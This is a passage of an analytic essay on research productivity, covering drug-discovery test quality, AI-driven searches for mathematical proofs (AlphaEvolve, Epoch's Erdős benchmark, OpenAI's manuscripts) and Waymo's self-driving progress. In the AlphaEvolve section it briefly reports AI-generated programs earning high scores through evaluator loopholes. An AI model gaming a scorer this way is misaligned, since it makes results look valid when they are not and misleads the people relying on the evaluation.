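With 10,000 compounds and a correlation of 0.4, testing a hundred times as many compounds helps about as much as raising the correlation to 0.5. Extra compounds add little because the bell curve has an even thinner tail than the exponential. When the correlation is 0.1, even testing a million compounds leads to a poor choice.

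Scannell and Bosley calculated the share of selected compounds that would work in patients, and found the same pattern. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased this share more than testing ten times as many compounds. They think many people in drug discovery would consider such a change small or undetectable. Using several mediocre tests was also worse than using one good one. In an example where a tenth of compounds are good, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 compounds to find each good one. Three tests in a row, with all the correlations at 0.6, need 70 and still let through more failures.

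The model shows that worse tests could have caused the decline, but it can't show that they did. Companies rarely know the correlation between a laboratory test and the result in patients, because they never give patients the compounds that fail the test. Scannell and Bosley offer a plausible reason why the tests in use might have become worse on average. Good tests, such as infecting animals with bacteria, led to good drugs. Once those drugs lost their patents and became cheap, companies had little reason to look for more and moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancer, for which laboratory tests are much worse at predicting results in patients.

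Scannell's later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, puts most weight on this growing stock of cheap drugs, which now account for over 90 per cent of American prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. He points out that new treatment ideas are easy to propose. Companies find it hard to tell which ones are good without expensive trials in people, and only about a tenth of the drugs that enter such trials win approval, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*.

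So the drug industry seems to lack a verifier more than it lacks compounds or targets. A sponsor could try to pay for one. Scannell thinks the market spends too little on better tests, because once a company proves in patients that a new test found a useful mechanism, its rivals can copy the mechanism without having paid for the test, whereas a new molecule can be patented. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials on the basis of laboratory models that, he says, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. More public money for better models might help, but nobody yet knows what a good model of a disease like Alzheimer's would look like.

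### Drug approvals since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. According to Scannell, American approvals have roughly doubled since then, from 20 to 30 a year, and drugs per dollar have risen modestly. The regulator's drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*).

The largest companies show a similar improvement. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2023) found in *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity* that 16 of them spent $1.54 trillion on research between 2001 and 2020 and launched 251 drugs, or $6.16 billion per drug. Their figures imply about $7 billion per drug in the first ten years and $5.7 billion in the second. The gain is real but tiny beside the earlier hundredfold fall, and they still call research productivity a "grand challenge" for the industry.

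Investors have seen less of a recovery. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* estimates that the return large companies can expect on their late-stage drugs fell from 10.1 per cent in 2010 to 1.2 per cent in 2022, then recovered to 7 per cent in 2025. Without the new obesity and diabetes drugs known as GLP-1 therapies, the 2025 figure would be 2.9 per cent. The cost of bringing one drug to market more than doubled over the same period, to $2.67 billion.

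Companies have also kept adding candidates. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* cites counts by the data firm Citeline, which show 5,995 drugs in development in 2001 and 23,875 in 2025. The count fell slightly in 2026, partly because Citeline changed how it collects its data. From 2001 to 2025 the pipeline grew about fourfold, while approvals roughly doubled.

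More than half of the drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, so each new drug now reaches fewer patients on average. Scannell thinks better tests help explain this pattern. Many rare diseases come from a fault in a single gene, and researchers can reproduce that fault in the laboratory and pick out the patients who have it. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases that have many causes. Rare-disease drugs also need smaller trials and get tax credits and longer protection from competitors in the United States, so the law probably explains part of the pattern too.

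## Paying AI systems to search for mathematical proofs

A drug company waits years to learn whether a compound works in patients, but a computer can check a mathematical proof far faster. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the steps before it. Because this check is fast and reliable, a sponsor can learn within weeks what results its search budget produces.

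Lean can't check whether the statement someone typed in is really the open problem, or whether the answer matters, so mathematicians still have to judge both (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Writing a proof in Lean can also take far more work than finding it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about points that lie exactly one unit apart. The argument filled 18 pages. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem missing from Lean's library.

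### How AlphaEvolve searches

For some problems, the answer is an object that a short program can score, so no proof checker is needed. One example is to join as many pairs of 50 points as possible with lines, without making a closed loop of three or four lines. A simple search starts with a random network, adds or removes one line at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the score.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind system that searches among computer programs instead. The user supplies a few simple starting programs and an evaluator, which runs each program and scores its output. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, rewrites some of the better programs. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best become the starting point for the next round.

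Mathematicians mostly used AlphaEvolve in a mode where each program searches for mathematical objects within a time limit of, say, 100 seconds. Each program gets the score of the best object it finds. One slow, expensive call to the language model can then start a cheap search through millions of candidates.

Google DeepMind (2025) tried the system on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result on roughly 75 per cent of them, improved on it in 20 per cent and fell short on the rest. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, then ran it on 67 problems, some already solved. It matched the best known result on most, improved on several and missed on others. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most.

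The same team tested the effect of extra computing. On one problem, runs with 20 parallel threads beat the published record much sooner than runs with two, but needed more calls to the language model in total, a small-scale example of the duplication penalty. A model that cost 15 to 30 times less per unit of text needed only about twice as many calls, so it cost less overall and beat the record for a few dollars. But on a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions.

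Expert advice also mattered. In one experiment, the mathematicians wanted the smallest set of points with a certain geometric property, and AlphaEvolve's first sets were much too large. They then told it how small a set could be, without explaining how to build one. It quickly came close to that size and eventually matched it. Programs also got high scores through loopholes, for example when the evaluator checked a condition only at selected points, although the condition had to hold everywhere.

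Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the system excels at finding results "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to work out. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to score. AI companies had announced several such proofs by the summer of 2026, but usually without disclosing how many problems their models had failed on or what the search had cost. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports both for a test on 68 open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them from the 652 still open. He chose problems that seemed the hardest and most interesting, and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

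Each AI model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours of working time. It worked without human help or internet access, but had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and its total rose to five.

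| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official run produced two solutions for about $20,000, or $10,000 each. All the attempts together produced five for more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 each. The three additional solutions therefore cost roughly $67,000 each. Spending rose elevenfold and solutions rose two and a half times, which is about what a duplication penalty of 0.4 would give, though five solutions are far too few to estimate the penalty reliably.

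The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600 in total. Nearly all the money went on attempts that failed, so prices that leave out failures can be very misleading. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the computing needed to find ten solutions it announced in August would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. That estimate appears to cover only the searches that succeeded.

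### What Astra's failures show

Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of the problems that Astra never solved, about three for each. Three failures on a problem are weak evidence that Astra cannot solve it. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 once each in three tries, and a problem with a one-in-three chance per try would go unsolved after three tries about 30 per cent of the time.

Given the 172 failures, the typical chance of success per attempt was probably not much above 1 per cent, and may have been far lower. If every attempt had a 5 per cent chance, 172 failures in a row would happen about once in 7,000 times. With a 1 per cent chance, they would happen 18 per cent of the time. If the chance is 1 per cent and each attempt costs roughly $1,000, the next solution would cost about $100,000 on average.

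A failed attempt doesn't prove that the model had no solution. It may have found a correct argument but reached the spending limit while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument used standard theorems missing from Lean's library. However, the official attempts that hit the limit were allowed to spend more than intended, because Epoch's software charged Astra at an older model's rates. These attempts actually spent $545 to $572 and still failed.

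Whether an attempt failed also depended on the model. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a newer, unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Dent's (2026) *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that, according to OpenAI, most of the results each came from one prompt to one AI agent.

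That is about one published group for every eleven problems. If the failures took as long as the successes, each published group took around 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, including the failures. OpenAI chose both the problems and which results to publish, so its success rate isn't comparable with Epoch's.

About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one invalidated it and two others that relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving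 problems*.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that were not checked in Lean. He wants OpenAI to publish the list of problems its model failed to solve, which would let outsiders calculate its success rate, as they can with Epoch's test.

Even a Lean proof can leave some confusion. On 8 September OpenAI announced that fluids obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. This would settle one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its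 model may have produced two different proofs.

That search was also far larger than the October ones. It used 10,000 AI agents, according to Quanta Magazine, and OpenAI said they took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations.

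Larger claims have followed. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, and a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. In November Alpöge, by then at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, that he found with the company's model Claude. Researchers have since verified the proof, according to 72news.ru's Russian summary of a Financial Times article, *FT* (2026). The claim is only weeks old, and mathematicians will want to check such a proof for much longer.

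### Search or training

Search may have replaced insight in mathematics, as it did in chess. Or the models may have absorbed the insight from human mathematics during training, and search only retrieves it. Scherer's formula is consistent with both explanations. Training raises p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, while a bigger search budget raises N, the number of attempts.

Epoch's results suggest that most of the progress came from a higher p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With the same tools and budget, four models solved nothing and Astra solved two problems. Spending eleven times as much on Astra solved three more, while a newer model solved many more a few weeks later, apparently with a single agent for most of them. Astra also solved problem 74 on all six attempts, one of which cost $47, so that problem required hardly any repeated attempts. Problems 548 and 571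 look more like cases where extra attempts helped.

Much of what the models learned came from people. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August had used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions already in print. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built.

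But the models did more than repeat what they had read. None of the 68 problems had a known solution in August 2026, and Astra's four proofs of problem 126 included three distinct arguments. Its proof of problem 548, a conjecture from 1962, is short and elegant in Bloom's view. It works by counting the same set of arrangements in two ways, which is a very old technique. A new arrangement of familiar steps was apparently enough to solve the problem, even though generations of specialists had left it open, which would normally suggest that it needed a new concept.

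It is hard to tell in advance whether a field needs more funding or new ideas, because a problem that experts have failed to solve for sixty years may need only more attempts by a person or AI system with a good sense of what to try. Bloom expected that solutions to his 68 problems would probably contain important new ideas, though he allowed that some might be simple. Mathematicians are still working out which of the solutions contain such ideas.

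### Problems that resist

AlphaEvolve needs a score that can rank one failed attempt above another. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues got further, and faster, by scoring the distances between cylinders instead of counting the touching pairs, because near misses then received partial scores. Lean gives no partial score for a failed proof, so a model searching for a proof has to estimate its own progress.

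That can't explain why some of the Erdős problems were solved and 51 were still open in late October, because every one of them had a proof checker and none had a partial score. The remaining ones may need a concept that nobody has, a longer proof than the budget allowed, or theorems that Lean's library lacks. Some could be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's basic assumptions. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums. Bloom says a single new insight might conceivably solve all seven, though it would surprise him. If one new method solved several of them, that would be good evidence that a concept had been missing.

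No program can verify other parts of mathematics, such as whether a definition is fruitful or a question is worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover the right lemmas (intermediate results) than to prove them. People also have to read any proof that nobody has formalised. In one project, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 AI-written proofs of ten problems, and they would have to repeat the work for every new system. OpenAI says its model has also proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics, but five physicists are holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct.

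Expert readers are therefore becoming the scarce resource. In August 2026, 25 per cent of new mathematics papers on the main preprint site acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. OpenAI plans to fund workshops on its results, but the number of people who know a narrow field well can't grow as quickly as the number of proofs. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, had spared him some technical difficulties in his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone yet understood it.

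## What investment bought in self-driving cars

Nobody can test whether a self-driving car is safe as quickly as a computer can check a formal proof, which may take only hours. Investors still put a great deal of money into self-driving cars from about 2015, but by 2022 the cars had given very few rides without a human driver. By 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, was carrying hundreds of thousands of passengers a week. Either the funding produced this result after a long delay, or ideas from elsewhere arrived in the meantime.

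### From desert races to paid rides

In 2004 the US defence agency DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over about 140 miles of desert. The best vehicle travelled a little over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six finished a course that imitated city streets with other traffic. Google hired some of the leading engineers and began its own project in 2009.

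The cars soon looked nearly ready. Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought at the time that the technology was very close, he said in an October 2025 interview quoted in the essay *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*. Investors seem to have drawn the same conclusion. According to McKinsey's *Start me up*, average investment in new transport technologies was seven times as high in 2014–18 as in 2010–13, though this includes ride-hailing and electric cars.

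| Date | Money and promises | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–15 | Google pays for its own project | 1.3 million miles, with a person ready to take over |
| 2016 | Ford promises driverless taxis by 2021 | |
| 2017 | General Motors promises them by 2019 | |
| 2018 | Waymo arranges to buy up to 82,000 cars | Waymo starts a paid service in Phoenix, with safety drivers |
| 2019 | Elon Musk predicts a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | |
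| 2020 | Waymo takes outside investment for the first time | Waymo opens rides with no driver to the public in part of Phoenix |
| 2022 | Share prices collapse and Ford's partner Argo closes | |
| January 2023 | | Waymo passes a million miles with nobody at the wheel |
| May 2024 | | Waymo reaches 50,000 paid rides a week |
| December 2024 | General Motors ends its robotaxi programme | |
| March 2026 | | Waymo reaches 500,000 paid rides a week |

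In 2018, Jaguar agreed to supply Waymo with up to 20,000 cars, and Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans. The journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025) that the Fiat Chrysler announcement excited him because he believed large-scale service was about to begin. But Waymo had only about 2,000 cars in service in August 2025. It could have bought many more, so a shortage of vehicles can't explain the delay.

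Investors lost patience in 2022. Fortune's *A long cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (2022) cites a count of 14 recently listed self-driving companies that had lost an average of 81 per cent of their value. Waymo's rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months, and the company aimed to reach a million a week by the end of 2026.

### The $100 billion estimate

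In 2022, articles often said the industry had spent about $100 billion with little to show for it, and usually credited the figure to the consulting firm McKinsey. The figure is hard to trace to a published calculation, and McKinsey's other totals differ widely. Spencer (2021) reported that $23 billion had gone into radar and cameras for self-driving cars since 2010, out of nearly $330 billion for all kinds of transport technology companies. Automotive World's *The road to robotaxis will be an iterative journey* credits McKinsey with an estimate of more than $200 billion for self-driving by 2022. McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* gives $231 billion for 612 companies between 2010 and 2025.

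McKinsey's totals count deals in which investors bought shares or whole companies, so part of the money went to earlier shareholders and paid for no research. *Looking under the hood* (2025) lists among the largest deals $31.5 billion for Arm, whose chip designs go mostly into phones, and $17.4 billion for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. If the $231 billion includes both, leaving them out reduces it to about $182 billion. The totals probably also leave out what carmakers spend in their own laboratories, since McKinsey suggests that carmakers often prefer to develop technology internally. So $100 billion is a believable order of magnitude for 2022, but it is not a measured research budget.

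On that figure, the industry had spent roughly $100,000 for each of the million miles that Waymo had driven without a driver by January 2023, as the company reported in *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). Including other companies' driverless miles would lower the cost per mile, but it would still have looked absurd. That cost was weak evidence about whether the research had failed, because Waymo's cars now cover 33 million miles in three months in California alone.

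In McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, industry leaders estimated that the spending needed before a first commercial launch was 30 to 100 per cent higher than they had thought in 2021. For trucks that drive a whole journey themselves, they put the spending needed at more than $4 billion. In a later survey, the expected date for robotaxis at scale slipped from 2029 to 2030, and the date for privately owned self-driving cars from 2030 to 2032, according to Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly*.

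### Waymo's rides and empty miles in late 2026

California's regulator publishes the most detailed figures on Waymo. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 per cent more than a year earlier, but only 8 per cent above the previous weekly peak in April. Rides dipped in the summer, when Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months.

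There is no such count for the whole country. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces a breakdown that implies at least 3,800 Waymo cars across 13 metropolitan areas at the start of September. That is less than 5 per cent of what Waymo could have bought under its 2018 deals. His estimate of about 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, looks too high because he assumes that the San Francisco area provides 1.4 million a month, which is close to the regulator's total for all of California. If Waymo's other cars were as busy as the 2,100 or so in California, the national total in September was nearer 650,000 a week, well short of the million.

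The California cars drove 33.3 million miles between July and September, 18 per cent more than in the previous three months, while the number of rides fell by 3 per cent. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1 to 47.9 per cent, so miles with a passenger grew by only about 4 per cent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing to serve new areas, or that Waymo may have placed them less efficiently while its freeway service was only partly back. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but if demand is the problem, neither a bigger research budget nor a new idea in driving software would directly fill the cars.

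Waymo staff still help the cars remotely, for example by choosing a lane when a car can't decide. They helped 161,824 times in the three months, or about once every 200 miles. Karpathy suspects that companies have partly moved the human driver to where passengers can't see them, though he says he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. A person who answers an occasional question also does much less than a driver.

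### Rare events and the march of nines

Almost all driving is easy. The hard part is the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter, such as a mattress on a freeway or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, has said that every week or month its cars meet something a person might see once in a lifetime. An American who drives 12,500 miles a year for sixty years covers 750,000 miles. Waymo's California cars now cover about 2.6 million miles a week, so they would meet a once-in-a-lifetime event three or four times a week.

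Karpathy calls the work of reducing failures a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent has two, and so on. In his experience each nine takes about the same amount of work, and Tesla gained two or three during his five years there. He says this is why it takes so long to get from a good demonstration to a product, where failures have serious consequences.

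Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and its makers want one every 100 million miles. They need six more nines of reliability, each a tenfold improvement. At Karpathy's rate that would take 10 to 15 years, even though the car already completes most short trips without a dangerous mistake. Tenfold effort would cut this to 3 to 5 years if the duplication penalty λ is 0.5. Karpathy's figures are rough impressions, but if they are right, the field is input-limited and has far more work left than a demonstration suggests. In the idea production function, a constant amount of work for each tenfold gain corresponds to a difficulty parameter φ of 1, which is milder than Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips.

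The cost of finding the failures may rise faster. To see a mistake 30 times, a company must drive 300,000 miles if it happens every 10,000 miles, and 300 million if it happens every 10 million. Simulations can reduce this distance by replaying and altering recorded scenes, though engineers have to know or guess what to put in them. A company can also pay for a larger fleet, which finds rare failures sooner.

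Drago Anguelov, who leads AI research at Waymo, said in 2021 that robust machine learning with almost no examples was "still an open research problem". Waymo's engineers dealt with it partly by adding expert knowledge to the software. The problem is closer to a missing idea than to a shortage of miles driven, although a company that can afford to drive enough miles may need the idea less.

### Proving that a car is safe

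Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they were at least as safe as people. They worked at RAND, the research organisation that had studied parallel projects in the 1950s. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 32,719 deaths in 2013, over nearly 3 trillion miles, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance of covering one mile without a death, R, is therefore 0.9999999891. If a self-driving car were exactly as dangerous, the chance that it would cover n miles without a death would be R^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the car is no more dangerous than people, this chance has to fall to 5 per cent, so

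n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(R) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, or 600 miles a day each. Such a fleet would need 12.5 years. Real robotaxis drive less because they stop for charging, cleaning and waiting for passengers, and Waymo's California cars average about 170 miles a day. Two further tests in the table take longer. Measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, which means driving 8.8 billion miles. Showing reliably that a car is 20 per cent safer than people would take 11.3 billion miles.

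| Cars | Miles a day each | 275 million miles | 8.8 billion miles | 11.3 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 12.5 years | 400 years | 518 years |
| 100 | 170 | 44 years | 1,420 years | 1,830 years |
| 3,800 | 170 | 14 months | 37 years | 48 years |
| 100,000 | 170 | 16 days | 17 months | 22 months |

This test gets shorter with every extra car, unlike a clinical trial that must follow each patient for five years. Driving 275 million miles at 25 miles an hour takes 11 million hours. If a safety driver costs $40 an hour, the wages come to $440 million, less than half of one per cent of the $100 billion estimate.

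But a company can't sensibly run the test until its software is nearly finished, because a large change to the software makes the earlier miles weaker evidence. Even a car that is safer than human drivers may fail. A car that causes deaths at half the human rate has only a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of the human rate has a 74 per cent chance. During tests with a safety driver, engineers also have to judge what the car would have done if the driver had not stepped in.

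Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars. They recommended simulations, pilot services and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Waymo's gradual expansion resembles this advice. The expansion also produces evidence on more common harms much sooner. Showing that a car injures people 20 per cent less often than human drivers do would take 161 million miles, which the California cars cover in about 15 months.

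Comparisons with human drivers need care. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California between July and September, or 6 per million miles. RAND's figure for crashes that human drivers reported is 1.9 per million miles. The two rates don't show that Waymo's cars are worse, because the regulator counts any contact, however slight, while people leave many small crashes unreported. Waymo's collision rate per mile fell by about 40 per cent from the previous three months.

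### A computer that fits in a car

A chatbot can run on thousands of chips in a data centre, but a car must carry the computer it relies on. At 30 miles an hour it travels about 13 metres a second, so it can't wait long for an answer over a mobile network, and the network may fail.

The battery also limits how much computing a car can do. An electric car with a 55-kilowatt-hour battery that lasts ten hours in slow traffic uses 5.5 kilowatts. Adding a computer that draws 100 watts, about the limit Tesla set for its own, would shorten that time by 2 per cent. A 1,000-watt computer would shorten it by 15 per cent, and one drawing the 2,500 watts that Brooks mentioned in 2019 would shorten it by 31 per cent. A sponsor can pay for better chips, and a taxi company can accept more charging than a private owner, but neither can buy chips that haven't been developed yet.

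Training happens outside the car, so companies can more easily pay for more of it. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025), tests whether more training still helps. The team used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers to train 84 models of different sizes, with training budgets that differed by a factor of more than 100. Each model receives five seconds of information about the road and nearby traffic, then predicts how up to eight vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will move over the next 11 seconds.

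The prediction error fell smoothly as training compute (the computation used to train a model) grew. This kind of regular relation is called a scaling law, and researchers had found a similar one for language models. The best use of ten times the compute was to train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Waymo can therefore use a lot of training compute and still get a model small enough to respond quickly in a car.

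Better prediction doesn't guarantee better driving, so the team also let the models drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled much more or much less distance than a human driver had in the same scene. Models trained with more compute failed less often. This is better evidence than a prediction score, but the failures include cars that drove too timidly as well as cars that crashed, so the result doesn't measure safety directly.

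The team found signs of a floor. Their data fit best if the error L depends on compute C as

L = a · C^b + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is the error that remains however much compute they add. Some error must remain, because nobody can know whether the next driver will turn left. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the floor partly reflects their limited data, the overlap between examples and the simplified description of each scene, all of which they could improve. Their budgets covered too narrow a range to settle this. Data may also become cheaper to collect, since ten miles of watching other cars taught the models about as much about driving as two or three miles of recording Waymo's own drivers.

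### Three explanations for the delay

One explanation is that missing ideas held the field back until methods that learn from data matured. The key methods came largely from outside the car industry. University researchers showed in 2012 that neural networks could recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. Baniodeh and colleagues use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 for translating languages, and treat each small movement of a car much as a language model treats a word. A DARPA prize ten times larger in 2004 would probably not have produced either method. However, Google's cars could already give flawless rides in about 2014, and Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver by 2020. After that, improvement looks gradual, and no single discovery seems to have started it.

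The second explanation is that a lack of inputs limited progress, and almost everyone underestimated how much was needed. This fits Karpathy's account, the rising cost estimates, Waymo's scaling results and the growth of Waymo's service about ten years after the funding surge began. The failures of other well-funded companies are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because few had started as early as Waymo and many were separately collecting similar data and solving the same problems. Duplication on this scale would make λ low.

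The surge in investment may have sped up robotaxis only a little. Google began paying for the leading project six years before the surge, and Waymo took no outside money until 2020. Competition may have led Google to spend more, but much of the investors' money went to companies that never carried passengers on a large scale.

Tesla could collect driving data from far more cars than Waymo. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* describes expecting this to be enough for cars that drive anywhere, then concluding by late 2025 that it wasn't. That suggests a missing idea was holding Tesla back. But Tesla also relied on cameras and a small computer in every car, while Waymo used more expensive sensors and detailed maps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

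A third explanation is that it took time to prove the cars safe and get permission to run them. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties only in August 2026, and Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said in 2025 that the real challenge was less the cars' technical ability than building confidence that they could manage any situation. This probably explains part of the slow expansion since 2020, but it explains the earlier delay less well. Arizona allowed cars without drivers in 2018, and Waymo had minivans on order, yet its service around Phoenix stayed small for years.

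The second explanation fits best for taxi services in selected cities from the mid-2010s on. Driving anywhere a person can, in any weather, is a harder goal that no company has reached. Waymo described snow as a continuing challenge in October 2025. Nobody yet knows whether more miles of driving and more compute will be enough to reach that goal.

### Christiano's bets and the comparison with AI

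In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets and lost them all. Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified by the deadline.

He had put the chance at 60 per cent in April 2016. Looking back, he thought 30 to 40 per cent would have been right on the same evidence, and 10 per cent about as unreasonable as 60. In July 2023 he guessed that the ten cities, out of the country's 50 largest, were about two and a half years away. Waymo's list included ten of the 50 by the summer of 2026, so his seven-year forecast was about three years too early.

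Christiano disputes that experts had been wildly optimistic. Most people he spoke to in 2016 thought 50% odds were too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought the estimate was crazy. He attributes the impression of optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. An investor can sensibly pay a high price for a small chance at an enormous market, so a funding surge doesn't show that the people doing the work expect to succeed soon. Still, some valuations were very generous. Transport Topics' *Driverless Car Development Taking Longer Than Anticipated* noted in 2022 that, seven years earlier, a Morgan Stanley analyst had assigned great value to a Tesla ride service that still didn't exist.

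Christiano's main lesson was that the gap between "pretty good" and "good enough" is much larger than outsiders can tell from test scores. He also decided to give sceptical forecasts only somewhat more weight, because an event with even odds often fails to happen.

Lee compared the mood in the AI industry in January 2025 with that of the self-driving industry in 2018. The comparison is a good reason to be wary of forecasts based on demonstrations. How much more we can infer from it depends on whether other work has the features that made driving slow to automate.

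Christiano thinks most work isn't like driving. A driver makes thousands of quick, irreversible decisions, and much of the job is avoiding rare failures. A programmer can test code and correct it before anyone uses it. An AI program that is right nine times out of ten can help a programmer who checks its work, but a taxi that drives well nine times out of ten still needs a driver. Driving may also be harder to automate than it looks, because evolution has made people very good at seeing and reacting, but much less so at science or engineering. And a company can enlarge a model in a data centre far more easily than one in a car.

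Karpathy agrees that much casual programming tolerates mistakes, but he thinks important software is more like driving, because a single error can expose the personal data of millions of people. For that kind of software, he expects each extra nine of reliability to take as long as it did at Tesla.

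## What money can and cannot buy in fusion power

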